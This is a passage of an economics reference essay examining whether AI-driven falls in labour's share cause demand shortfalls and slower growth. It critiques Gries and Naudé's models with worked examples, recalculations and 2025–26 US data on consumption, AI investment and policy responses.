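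The richest 0.00001% of Americans, about 20 people, have combined fortunes equal to 12% of a year's national output, compared with about 3% for the same fraction at the height of the Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century. NJFAC's *Falling wages, surging wealth* (2026), an article that a jobs campaign circulated, cites these figures from data by the economists Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez. Economists using other methods get somewhat different numbers.

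These fortunes are poor evidence of how income is currently divided. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so enthusiasm about AI can make its owners far richer before AI has taken any income from workers. Gries and Naudé's model does not include this effect, because it values financial wealth at what investors have paid to launch products.

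## How weak consumer demand can hold back long-run growth

Naudé and colleagues stress in the 2024 chapter that narrow AI's effect on growth depends on the growth model's assumptions. Assumptions about who spends, who saves and what firms invest in mainly determine whether a lower labour share weakens demand.

### Who spends and who saves

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Gries and Naudé justify their assumption that workers spend all their wages and nobody else consumes. Workers in the model are too impatient to save and cannot borrow, so they spend exactly what they earn. Financiers do consume, but their consumption grows more slowly than the economy, so its share of national income shrinks towards zero. The assumption that financiers save everything therefore holds only in the long-run limit.

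The appendix gives no similar argument for AI specialists, who also live on wages. In standard models, households that plan ahead do not accumulate wealth they will never use, but the appendix omits this condition. Whether real owners save nearly this much is an empirical question.

Investment in the model is the total cost of launching new products. Every launch costs the same, so if 100 products are launched at a cost of 4 each, investment is 400. This spending does not build up a stock of machines. The model departs from Say's law because extra saving does not lead to more launches.

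### How a lower labour share reduces demand

Since workers spend all their wages, consumption is the labour share, *c*, times national income. Investment makes up the rest of demand. Leaving out the cost of search, which comes in below, spending matches income when

demand = investment / (1 − c)

This is the multiplier of Keynesian economics. In the earlier example, national income is 800 and the labour share is 50%. If firms invest 400, that spending becomes income, of which workers receive and spend 200. That 200 becomes income in turn, of which workers receive and spend 100, and so on. Total income comes to 800, which is also what the economy can produce.

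Now let AI become twice as good, with σ at 2 and the task cutoff fixed as before. If investment does not change, the figures become

| | Before | After AI doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share, c | 50% | 44% |
| Investment | 400 | 400 |
| Demand | 800 | 713 |
| Capacity | 800 | 1,036 |
| Investment needed to buy all output | 400 | 581 |

Demand falls by about 11%, while capacity grows by about 30%, in line with human services. Investment would have to rise by about 45% to close the gap.

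Saving still equals investment, but only because income falls. If the economy produced at capacity, specialists, owners and financiers would save 56% of 1,036, or 581, but firms want to invest only 400. Income therefore falls to 713, where those groups save 400. In a standard growth model, firms would invest all 581, and the same loss of labour income would put the economy on a higher path.

The shortage arises only if labour's share falls. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, doubling the AI-to-labour ratio raised labour's share from 50% to 60%. Demand would then grow by 25% and capacity by 20%, so AI would cause no shortage.

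### How selling takes the place of production

In Gries and Naudé's model, a gap of this size shows up as people selling things instead of making them, rather than as the unsold goods and idle workers one might expect.

Suppose a firm can make 100 units but expects to sell only 90. It cannot see that demand is weak everywhere, so it thinks customers know too little about its products and prices, and it moves staff from production to promotion. The model assumes that an extra hour of selling brings in more revenue than an extra hour of production as long as some goods remain unsold. The firm therefore keeps moving staff until it expects to sell everything it makes. It might end up making 94 units and selling all of them.

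Customers also have trouble finding what they want, and they spend a fraction θ of their wages on searching. This reduces what they spend on goods, so demand becomes

demand = investment / (1 − c × (1 − θ))

If workers in the original economy spent 10% of their wages on search, demand would be 727 instead of 800. In the formula, this money is lost. In practice, money spent on a trip to the shops or a subscription to a product-testing magazine is somebody's revenue and supports demand like any other purchase.

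Like Gries and Naudé's model, *Firm Dynamics with Frictional Product and Labor Markets* assumes that firms have to work for their customers. It includes search in the product market because firms spend substantial time and money on sales and marketing. In the model, the cost of winning customers makes firms adjust slowly when their productivity changes. Its parameters come from data on German manufacturers, whereas Gries and Naudé do not estimate theirs.

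The deployment rate, ω, is actual output divided by potential output. In the model, this equals H_Q / H, the fraction of human services that goes into production. If 80 out of 100 units of human services make goods and 20 sell them, the deployment rate is 80% and the economy loses 20% of its potential output.

This measure counts all selling as waste, including advice that helps a customer choose the right product. But it compares actual and potential output for the same range of products, so it leaves out any loss to the economy when fewer new products reach the market.

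### How demand limits new products

Weak demand also affects growth, because new products need buyers. Gries and Naudé write the number that enter the market as

new products = (demand for inputs)^m × (inventions)^(1−m)

Demand for inputs is the total quantity of intermediate products that firms buy. The market-entry weight, *m*, lies between zero, at which every invention would reach the market, and one, at which only demand would matter. If *m* is one half, an 11% fall in demand for inputs reduces the number of new products by about 6%.

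Fewer launches also mean less investment, which lowers demand again. In the example above, investment stayed at 400. If it follows the market-entry equation instead, with *m* at one half and no search costs, the initial 11% fall in demand grows to about 20%, and investment drops to 357. Output in this calculation depends on the labour share, the cost of a launch and the supply of inventions, regardless of how much the economy could produce.

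Weak demand lowers the growth rate permanently only under an additional assumption. Suppose the number of inventions grows by 2% a year whatever happens in the market, and weak demand initially limits the growth of products to 1%. Each year's inventions then become more numerous relative to the products already on sale, which speeds up the growth of products. If *m* is one half and firms keep buying the same quantity of each product, growth would reach about 1.5% after a century and eventually approach 2%. The economy would lose a great deal of output while its growth rate recovered.

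Gries and Naudé do not get this result, because they set the number of products on the market equal to the number of inventions when they derive the growth rate. This seems inconsistent with their premise that some inventions never find a buyer. Their formula would be right if inventors built only on products that had reached the market, since fewer launches would then lead to fewer inventions later. But the papers say inventions come from outside the model.

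### Why the shortfall can last

Gries and Naudé need to explain why the economy does not return to its potential. They use the "no-expectation-error equilibrium" defined in Gries (2020), *A New Theory of Demand-Restricted Growth*. In this equilibrium, people's expectations are correct on average, so nobody has a reason to change their plans. Gries relates the concept to Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

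Suppose a firm expects ten salespeople to be enough, but month after month 5% of its goods remain unsold. It hires more salespeople and stops adjusting once average sales match its plan, even though sales still vary from month to month. Customers adjust their search effort in the same way.

At that point there is no visible sign that the economy could produce more, because firms sell what they make and everybody has work. Gries and Naudé call the loss a "hidden inefficiency". If one firm moved its salespeople back to production, it would make more goods but fail to sell some of them, and it is too small to raise total demand by itself.

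Expectations can also be correct when the economy is at full potential. Gries notes that growth follows the standard process when actual and potential earnings are equal. The equilibrium concept therefore explains why a shortfall might persist, but only the assumptions about spending and selling can explain why it arises.

### Why prices and interest rates do not close the gap

Economists usually attribute weak demand to prices that adjust slowly. *The Theory of Effective Demand* (2016), a textbook chapter, presents the theory of menu costs, in which firms leave prices alone because changing them is costly. This theory can explain a recession, but it is a poor explanation for a shortfall in demand that lasts decades, because firms eventually change their prices.

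Prices are generally flexible in *Income polarization and stagnation in a stochastic model of growth* (Gries, 2020), which presents an earlier model with the same selling mechanism. Flexible prices do not fix weak demand in Gries and Naudé's model either, because it measures all incomes and costs in units of final output. If every price and wage falls by 10%, workers earn 10% less, pay 10% less and buy the same goods as before. The model also contains no cash that would buy more at lower prices.

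If prices fell and wages did not, labour's share of income would rise, and this would raise demand. The model excludes this by tying wages to what workers add to output. It also assumes that a firm with unsold goods can only put more people into selling, when a real firm could also cut its prices.

The interest rate doesn't correct weak demand either. In standard theory, when people want to save more than firms want to invest, the interest rate falls until the two match. In Gries and Naudé's model, the interest rate is a new product's yearly profit divided by the cost of launching it. If a product earns 2 a year and costs 40 to launch, the rate is 5%. Weak demand lowers the profit and therefore the interest rate, but workers still spend all their income, owners still save all of theirs, and the number of launches still depends only on demand for inputs and the supply of inventions.

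This last assumption is the hardest to defend. An entrepreneur who can borrow at 2% should be willing to launch some products that would be unprofitable at 5%. If launches responded to the interest rate, the savings of AI's owners would finance at least part of the missing investment.

*Inequality and Aggregate Demand* (Auclert and Rognlie, 2018) studies inequality in a more conventional model, where the long-run interest rate is already depressed. Higher inequality reduces output in the short run because people with lower incomes spend more of any extra income, but the effect is small in both the model and the data. The long-run effect can be large if inequality comes from greater risk to each person's income, but it is small if inequality comes from lasting differences between people. A permanent shift of income from workers to AI's owners looks more like a lasting difference, although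 the model does not describe that case exactly.

### What the size of the sales friction does

The sales friction measures how hard it is to match goods with customers. In the 2020 and 2021 papers it determines how many people work in selling:

human services in selling = friction × (1 − θ)

The more customers search, the fewer people firms need in selling. The equation can be solved together with the demand and market-entry equations. Suppose *H* is 100, the friction is 40 and *m* is one half, and suppose workers initially spend half of their wages on search. Doubling AI then has these effects:

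| | Before | After AI doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Human services, H | 100 | 130 |
| In production, H_Q | 80 | 100 |
| In selling | 20 | 30 |
| Share of wages spent on search, θ | 50% | 25% |
| Deployment rate, ω | 80% | 77% |

Capacity grows by 30% but output by only 25%, because 50% more people now work in selling. This matches Gries and Naudé's account, but they also describe customers as putting resources into overcoming the mismatch, whereas here customers search less after AI improves. Output rises only because this drop in search frees wages for buying goods. Without it, demand would hold output down regardless of capacity.

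The example also shows a gap in the model's accounts. In the first column, workers buy a quarter of national output, so investment has to absorb the other three quarters, but specialists, owners and financiers together receive only half of national income. Gries and Naudé leave out the cost of search when they check that saving can pay for investment. If that cost is included, someone would have to lend firms the money that workers spent on looking for goods, and the model does not specify who receives it.

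If the friction is small, the equations may have no sensible solution. Suppose the friction is 12.5, and the economy starts with 10 units of human services used in selling and workers spending 20% of their wages on search. After AI doubles, demand would match output only if workers spent minus 7% of their wages on search.

A very large friction is no better. Sellers cannot use more human services than the economy has, so customers have to make up the difference by searching. If the friction were ten times *H*, workers would spend at least 90% of their wages on search and buy almost nothing.

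This affects one of the main results of the 2021 paper, that AI lowers the deployment rate if the friction is large enough. Gries and Naudé's condition, combined with the selling equation, implies that the friction is large enough if workers' purchases are less than (1−m)/(2−m) of national income, which is one third if *m* is one half. With a labour share of 50%, workers would have to spend more than a third of their wages on search. An economy that meets this condition would be odd, though the result can also hold under a weaker one, because a falling labour share also lowers the deployment rate.

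The source of the friction is also odd. In the model, a firm's sales problem equals the overall shortage of demand multiplied by an obstacle specific to that firm. The average shortage is zero in equilibrium, since all output is sold. A friction remains only because firms' own obstacles tend to be worse when demand is low.

For example, suppose demand is 10% above output half the time and 10% below it the other half. If the obstacle is 0.2 in good times and 0.8 in bad times, a firm's sales problem averages 3%. If the obstacle were 0.5 all the time, the average would be zero, no one would need to work in sales, and the deployment rate would be 100%. The model's lasting loss of output therefore requires fluctuations in demand as well as a low labour share. Converting the 3% into a number of salespeople would require evidence on how much each one achieves, which the papers do not provide.

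In the 2018 paper, firms instead gave up part of their output to pay for promotion, and the friction grew when demand weakened. If frictions averaged 25%, Gries and Naudé's formula implied that firms would spend 10% of output on promotion. This version fits the idea of a demand shortage better because weaker demand directly makes selling harder.

In the later papers, the friction stays the same size however good AI becomes. But Gries and Naudé's example of a new product that contains AI is a robot that assists online shoppers. Such a robot would help people find what they want with less searching and selling, and in the model a smaller friction moves people back into production.

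## Whether owners' spending, investment and policy fill the gap in demand

In Gries and Naudé's model, a lower labour share causes a lasting shortage of demand because specialists and owners spend nothing, firms do not invest what those groups save, and no government or central bank responds. American data from 2025 and 2026 contradict all three assumptions to some degree.

### How much of an extra dollar the rich spend

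The marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an additional dollar that a household spends. Danish tax records from 2000 to 2016 suggest that it is high even for people with large incomes. Taxpayers in the top bracket spent about 60% of a temporary rise in income within a year, according to researchers writing on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, a Boston Fed study based on a long-running survey of American families, puts the overall figure much lower, at about 10%. It also finds that wealthier households spend less of any extra income.

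These estimates differ on how much people spend, but the size of the shortage depends more on the difference in spending between groups. Suppose specialists, owners and financiers spent 60% of their income instead of nothing. In the earlier example, investment of 160 would then sustain output of 800, instead of the 400 needed before. But if labour's share fell from 50% to 44% and investment did not change, demand would still fall by 11%, the same as when those groups saved everything. Each dollar that moves from a worker to an owner now reduces spending by only 40 cents, but the multiplier is larger, so the two effects cancel out.

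Owners' spending makes the gap easier to fill. For demand to match everything the economy could produce after AI doubles, investment would have to rise by 72 instead of 181. But the fall in demand becomes smaller only if workers also save. Demand would fall by about 7% if workers spent 90% of their income and everyone else spent 60%, and it would not fall if all groups spent the same fraction.

### Top earners' share of American consumption

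Estimates of how much of America's consumer spending comes from the rich differ by a factor of two.

| Estimate | Group | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, early 2026 | Top 10% by income | over 45% |
| BLS household survey, 2024 | Top 10% | 22.9% |
| Government prototype combining survey and national accounts, 2023 | Top 10% | 25.7% |
| Moody's, early 2026 | Top 20% | 60% |
| Dallas Fed, average for 2020 to mid-2025 | Top 20% | 57% |

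Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains why the Moody's and BLS estimates differ. Moody's estimates each income group's saving from data on financial assets, then subtracts it from the group's disposable income to get spending. The BLS asks households what they spend, but its survey captures less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts and almost certainly includes too few billionaires.

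The trend is also disputed. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported a Moody's estimate that the top tenth accounted for 49.2% of spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1989. But in the survey, their share fell from 23.5% in 2014 to 22.9% in 2024. Moody's chief economist, Mark Zandi, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that he was more confident in the historical trend than in the levels.

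The Dallas Fed used a variation of Moody's method that accounts for taxes. It found that between the 1990s and the early 2020s, the top fifth's share of income rose from 54% to 60%, while its share of consumption rose from 53% to 57%. If these figures are right, the top fifth spent much of its gains, but less than other households would have. The shift in income would then weaken demand, but by less than in a model where owners never spend.

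### Spending out of stock market gains

In 2026 American consumption grew much faster than wages. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that consumption rose at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate, while the total wage bill had risen only 0.6% in a year after inflation. Baker attributes the difference mainly to better-off households spending some of their stock market gains. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) cites Moody's figures showing that, in the year to early 2026, spending by the richest fifth grew by 4% after inflation while spending by everyone else did not grow.

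Household stock holdings rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 (Peck and Phillips, 2026, *AI wealth effect*). Economists disagree about how much of such a gain people spend. The conventional estimate is about 3 cents a year for each dollar, so this one quarter's gain would add roughly $320 billion to annual spending. The economist Jason Furman thinks the figure has been closer to 1 cent since the pandemic, because consumption has not become an unusually large share of national output (reported in Baker, 2026, *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*). That would reduce the extra spending to about $107 billion. Mitra and Rapach (2026, *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*) find instead that the response has become stronger over time.

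The concentration of stock ownership is one reason to expect stock market gains to raise spending only modestly. The accounting firm RSM cites a 2025 Federal Reserve study in which the top fifth of earners spent 0.8 cents of each additional dollar of wealth and everyone else spent 7.5 cents. The top fifth also holds 87% of stocks. At those rates, each dollar of stock market gains would add about 1.7 cents of spending. However, the study covered all kinds of wealth, and Swedish research found a narrower gap in spending rates for stocks.

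Even a small effect matters for the demand argument because owners can start spending as soon as share prices rise, before workers have lost much income to AI. That spending disappears if share prices fall. Baker calculates that a 30% fall in the market would cut annual consumption by $720 billion, or a little over 2% of US output, if people spend 3 cents of each dollar of stock wealth. The cut would be $240 billion at Furman's figure of 1 cent.

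### What the AI building boom adds to demand

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Forecasts for 2026 kept rising. In February, the investment firm Apollo expected the largest data-centre companies to spend about $646 billion, or 2% of US output (Fortune, 2026). By October, those four companies' plans alone totalled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this money pays for things other than AI.

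A boom in data centre construction adds to demand long before the centres produce anything, because it pays construction workers, electricians and equipment makers. But American suppliers receive only part of the money, since most of the chips and servers come from abroad. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production inside a country, so statisticians count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged.

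Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, estimate the contribution of AI-related spending to American growth after subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth:

| Quarter | AI-related spending | Net imports | Net contribution |
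|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so AI spending accounted for about a third of growth. By the third quarter the two sides were again roughly equal, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Imports also help to explain why estimates for 2025 differed so much. Gizmodo reports that Goldman Sachs thought AI added "basically zero" to growth that year, while Furman calculated that information equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half. Furman's figure does not subtract imports.

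Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) goes too far in the other direction when it infers that AI investment is holding the American economy back. It reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter. But statisticians subtract these imports only to remove foreign goods they have already counted as investment, so without the imports, the investment figure would have been lower too.

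The imports do not reduce demand in the world economy as a whole, because they are sales for producers in places such as Taiwan and South Korea. Gries and Naudé's model has no foreign trade, so worldwide demand is the better comparison. By that measure, AI has created far more demand than the American growth figures suggest.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the total effect on the United States. He estimated that the building boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and that the boom and the rise in stock prices together had raised it by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small partly because the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above target. In those conditions, the central bank responds to extra demand by raising interest rates,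 which reduces other spending.

Baker's figures show some of this displacement. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, housing construction shrank in six of the seven quarters to the third quarter of 2026, and some businesses cannot find construction workers. An economy short of demand would have idle builders, so American output in 2026 seems to be limited mainly by supply, even with labour's share of income at a record low.

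### How long the boom can last

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment rose from 1% to 2% of national output in a year, it would add about one percentage point to that year's growth, leaving aside imports and the multiplier. If it then stayed at 2%, it would still support the level of demand but add nothing to growth. Falling back to 1% would subtract a point.

Investment in data centres is likely to fall once companies have as much computing power as they want. If equipment wears out at 15% a year, a rate that Fornaro and Wolf use for capital in general, data centres worth $1 trillion would need about $150 billion of replacement investment a year, while building them in two years would take more than $500 billion a year. Spending could stay high only if more computing kept paying for itself, which depends on how much customers buy.

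Economists mostly expect that the American economy would slow but avoid a recession if the AI boom ended. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the forecasting firm Capital Economics holds this view, provided demand for AI services holds up. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn argues that imports would fall along with investment. He also cites an estimate that rising share prices caused about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. Since consumption was growing by 2.5% a year in late 2026, losing the boost from share prices would not by itself make the economy shrink.

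The danger is greater if investment and share prices fall together. Baker thinks this would almost certainly cause a recession. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks stock wealth supports demand more than AI investment does, but is a more fragile source of support. Baker and Bivens are worried about a sudden loss of confidence in AI, whereas Gries and Naudé expect demand to weaken because AI succeeds.

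### How policy can turn a slump into a boom

Fornaro and Wolf examine that second possibility. In their model, workers spend all their wages, as in Gries and Naudé's, but capital owners also consume. Owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Advances in AI raise the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so capital's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that machines do.

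Fornaro and Wolf first suppose that the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. If capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43%, as in their numerical example, output eventually falls to 40/43 of its former level, or from 100 to about 93. Owners' total income stays at 40, so they have no reason to spend or invest more, and workers' income drops from 60 to 53. Wages adjust slowly, so the slump also causes unemployment, whereas in Gries and Naudé's model everyone keeps a job.

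If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, output gradually rises by 10%, first through investment in machines and later through consumption. Workers' income falls at first but ends up at about 63, compared with 60 originally, because output grows from 100 to 110 while their share of it falls only from 60% to 57%. The same improvement in AI can therefore cause a 7% loss or a 10% gain, depending on the interest rate. Gries and Naudé miss this possibility because neither owners' spending nor investment responds to the interest rate in their model.

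Inflation is the first of two difficulties for monetary policy. Early in the transition, machines replace workers faster than productivity rises, so firms will keep everyone employed only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise for that to happen. If the central bank prevented this inflation, some workers would be unemployed.

The second is the zero lower bound, the point at which a central bank cannot cut interest rates further. The investment boom raises the natural rate of interest, but once the boom subsides, weak consumption by workers lowers the rate below its starting point. In the simulation that reaches the bound, the safe interest rate starts at only about 0.5%. Once at the bound, the economy remains below its potential, and low investment reduces that potential too.

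The United States in 2026 resembles the first phase of the model, with heavy investment, inflation above target and rising interest rates. Peck and Phillips put the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.30% at the start of October, so the Fed probably has considerable room to cut rates if demand weakens. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model, since a large investment boom in any industry could have similar effects.

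Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidies for employment or, equivalently, cuts in taxes on labour. A subsidy makes workers cheaper for firms, which holds down prices, and raises workers' income, which supports demand. In their example, a subsidy of 5% of labour costs, funded by a tax on capital owners, would bring workers' share of income back from 57% to 60%. The timing of the subsidy matters because at full employment the extra consumption forces interest rates up and crowds out investment. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, since AI might also raise demand in ways their model leaves out, such as by speeding up scientific discovery.

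### When firms automate away each other's customers

A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all of the cost saving but loses little revenue, because workers spend most of their wages at other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem.

Suppose a task costs a firm $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does. Automating it saves $70, minus the cost of integrating AI into the firm's operations, which rises with each further task. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and normally spend half of their income on this industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales. If the integration cost rises at a suitable rate, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would make the most profit if each stopped at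 35%.

A firm that holds back from automating still loses customers because of its rivals' automation, and it gives up its own savings. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss, while a monopolist bears all of it and automates the right amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. In the example, the tax would be $31.50 per task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on other firms.

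The paper's argument about lost customers is a weaker case for a slump than it might seem. In the basic model, each firm produces the same quantity whatever it automates, and the price falls until buyers take all of it. Automation can therefore reduce profits and wages but not output, and the paper's measure of the loss leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry, and it has no central bank. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

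### The "doom loop" debate of 2026

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by Citrini Research founder James Van Geelen and entrepreneur Alap Shah, brought the idea to a wide audience in February 2026. Brady (2026) summarises its imagined economy as one in which AI is very good for profits and disastrous for demand. In the scenario, by June 2028 American unemployment is 10.2%, the stock market has fallen by 38%, and companies are caught in a cycle of replacing staff and losing customers that has "no natural brake" (IBTimes UK, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*).

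The essay drew quick replies from economists, including Shearing of Capital Economics in *On that AI “doom loop”*. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports another, from the trading firm Citadel Securities. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) gives a common objection, that productivity booms have historically led to growth. This is true of the past, but people who lost work to earlier machines eventually found new jobs and spent their wages, and Citrini's scenario is about what happens if people who lose work to AI don't.

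A bigger problem for the scenario is that companies as a group cannot earn high profits unless somebody buys what they sell. If workers buy less, profits hold up only if owners, investing firms, governments or foreigners buy more, and in that case demand has not collapsed. A single company can profit from layoffs while its customers work elsewhere, but in the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe, owners as a group end up with no more income than before.

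Policy can also slow the cycle. A central bank would cut interest rates long before unemployment reached 10%, and with prices falling, it would not have to hold back for fear of inflation. If rates reached zero, the government could still spend more or send people money. These measures might come late or be too small, so a severe recession is possible, but an endless spiral would require governments to do nothing for years.

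### Transfers and wider ownership

Governments can also support demand by moving income toward people who spend it. In Gries and Naudé's terms, this separates workers' spending from their wages. In the earlier example, AI lets the economy produce 1,036, but workers earn only 455 and firms invest 400. A transfer of 181 from specialists and owners to workers would close the gap in demand. That is about 17% of national income, far more than the six-point fall in labour's share, because the transfer also has to pay for the extra output AI makes possible. If investment rose or owners spent some of their income, a smaller transfer would be enough.

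Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would not reduce excessive automation, because a firm saves just as much by automating whether or not its customers receive the payment. But the payment does raise total spending in their model, so it could fill a gap in demand even if firms still automated too much.

Wider ownership of companies would also support demand, because workers would receive and spend part of the profits from automation. But it would do little to change how much firms automate. In the ten-firm example, giving workers all of the profits would reduce automation only from 66.5% to 63.6% of tasks, because each firm's automation would still mostly reduce other firms' sales. Firms would not share profits voluntarily either, since each dollar a firm gave away would bring it only 5 cents in sales.

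### A temporary slump or a permanent limit

A temporary slump is the more likely form of demand shortage. It could happen if firms automated quickly while AI investment and share prices were falling, especially if inflation kept the central bank from responding. Each of these steps is plausible under standard theories of spending.

Weak demand would limit growth permanently only if owners kept saving most of a growing income, either investment did not respond to low interest rates or central banks ran out of room to cut them, and governments tolerated the shortage for decades. This is possible, since Fornaro and Wolf's model economy does not leave the zero lower bound by itself. The New York Fed's finding that the labour share and the natural rate of interest have fallen together for 25 years also gives it some support. But the limit would then come from interest rates and political choices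 as much as from AI, and a government could remove it with subsidies or transfers.

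## What the model says about the growth rate

In three papers, Gries and Naudé reached different conclusions about how better AI affects the growth rate. In 2018 they found that it raises growth unless AI can replace labour very easily. In 2020 they found that growth is likely to fall if AI advances far enough and σ is high. In 2021 they found that growth rises, but by less than it would if demand kept up with capacity.

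The differences come partly from mistakes in the algebra. The checks and examples below are this reference's own calculations from the papers' equations, and they change two of the three results:

| Paper | Stated effect of better AI on growth | Effect that the equations imply |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rises unless σ is very high | Falls if σ is above one, rises if it is below one |
| 2020 | Falls if AI and σ are large enough | Rises |
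| 2021 | Rises, but stays below potential | Rises, but stays below potential |

### Why growth falls in the 2018 model

Firms in the 2018 model sell only a fraction λ of what they could produce, because promoting their goods uses up the rest. Growth depends on how many intermediate products firms buy, and they buy more if λ or human services, *H*, are higher:

growth = k₁ × (λ^(1/(1−α)) × H)^m × (rate of invention)^(1−m)

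where k₁ is a constant and *m* is the market-entry weight. Since AI raises *H*, it seems to raise growth. But a firm with more capacity and no more customers sells a smaller fraction of what it could make, so λ depends on *H* too:

λ^(1/(1−α)) = k₂ × (ν/(1−c))^(1/(1−m)) × (rate of invention) / H

Here ν is the cost of launching a product and *c* is labour's share of income. When the second formula replaces λ in the first, the two *H*s cancel:

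growth = k₃ × (ν/(1−c))^(m/(1−m)) × (rate of invention)

The economy's capacity no longer matters. AI can change growth only by changing labour's share of income, so growth falls whenever that share does.

If *m* is one half, growth is proportional to 1/(1−c). In the running example, with σ at 2 and a fixed task cutoff, doubling AI lowers labour's share from 50% to 44% and growth from 2.0% to about 1.8% a year. With σ at 0.5, the same doubling raises labour's share to 60% and growth to 2.5%. The effect of more AI on growth therefore switches from positive to negative when σ passes exactly one, well below the very high values Gries and Naudé had in mind.

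They reach a different result because they drop the exponent *m* from *H* when they work out how the growth rate changes. In their formula, 1% more human services raises growth by 1%, before allowing for λ, but the increase should be only *m* percent. With this error, growth in the example would rise slightly to 2.03% instead of falling to 1.8%.

The slip matters even more if AI keeps improving. Once AI does nearly all the work in the 2018 model, *H* grows as fast as AI does. If AI then improves by 10% a year and *m* is one half, the printed formula implies that the growth rate rises by about 5% a year, from 2.0% to 2.1% and so on, eventually becoming explosive. With the exponent restored, growth instead declines towards 1.0% as labour's share approaches zero. The corrected 2018 model supports the prediction of slow growth much better than the published one.

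### Why growth rises in the later models

In the 2020 and 2021 models, people move between production and selling, and growth depends on the human services that remain in production, *H_Q*:

growth = k × H_Q^m × (rate of invention)^(1−m)

Better AI therefore raises growth if it raises *H_Q*. Whether it does depends on the sign of this sum:

H × (percentage change in H) + (H − H_Q) × (percentage change in labour's share)

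The first part is the gain in capacity. The second is the effect on demand, which is negative if labour's share falls. The weight on the demand effect, *H* minus *H_Q*, is the amount of human services used in selling.

In the 2020 paper, Gries and Naudé try to prove that the second part can outweigh the first. But they swap the weights in their proof, so the larger one multiplies the fall in labour's share instead of the rise in *H*. The argument fails when this error is corrected.

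The formulas in the 2021 paper show that the sum is always positive. One percent more AI raises *H* by 1% times the specialists' share of the income from human services. The percentage fall in labour's share is that same number multiplied by

(σ − 1 + T) / σ

where *T* measures the effect of moving the task cutoff and lies between zero and one. The fraction is therefore always less than one, so labour's share falls by a smaller percentage than *H* rises. It also has the smaller weight, because only some human services are in selling. Growth rises whatever the value of σ.

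In the example, specialists start with a third of the income from human services, so a 1% increase in AI raises *H* by 0.33%. With σ at 2, the same increase lowers labour's share by 0.17% if the cutoff stays fixed and by at most 0.33% if the cutoff moves.

Gries and Naudé (2021) accept that the overall effect is positive unless AI reduces demand in some additional way. Yet later in the same section of the paper, they describe an economy on "a long-term path of stagnating growth". Their equations show a falling deployment rate, but growth can still rise while that rate falls.

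### Solving the 2021 model

Suppose an economy has 1.8 units of human services, of which 1.5 produce goods and 0.3 sell them. The sales friction is 0.6, a little smaller relative to the economy than in the earlier example, and growth is 2.0% a year. As before, *m* is one half, σ is 2, the cutoff is fixed and labour's share starts at 50%.

With these values, the model's equations for selling and demand combine into one:

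√H_Q × (1 − c × (H − H_Q) / 0.6) = 0.919

The number on the right comes from the starting position, where √1.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6) is 0.919. Doubling AI raises *H* to 2.33 and lowers *c* to 0.44. The equation then holds if *H_Q* is about 1.88. Since growth is proportional to the square root of *H_Q*, it rises to 2.0% × √(1.88/1.5), or about 2.2%. The same steps give the results for larger improvements in AI:

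| AI compared with the start | H | H_Q | Share of wages spent on search | Deployment rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
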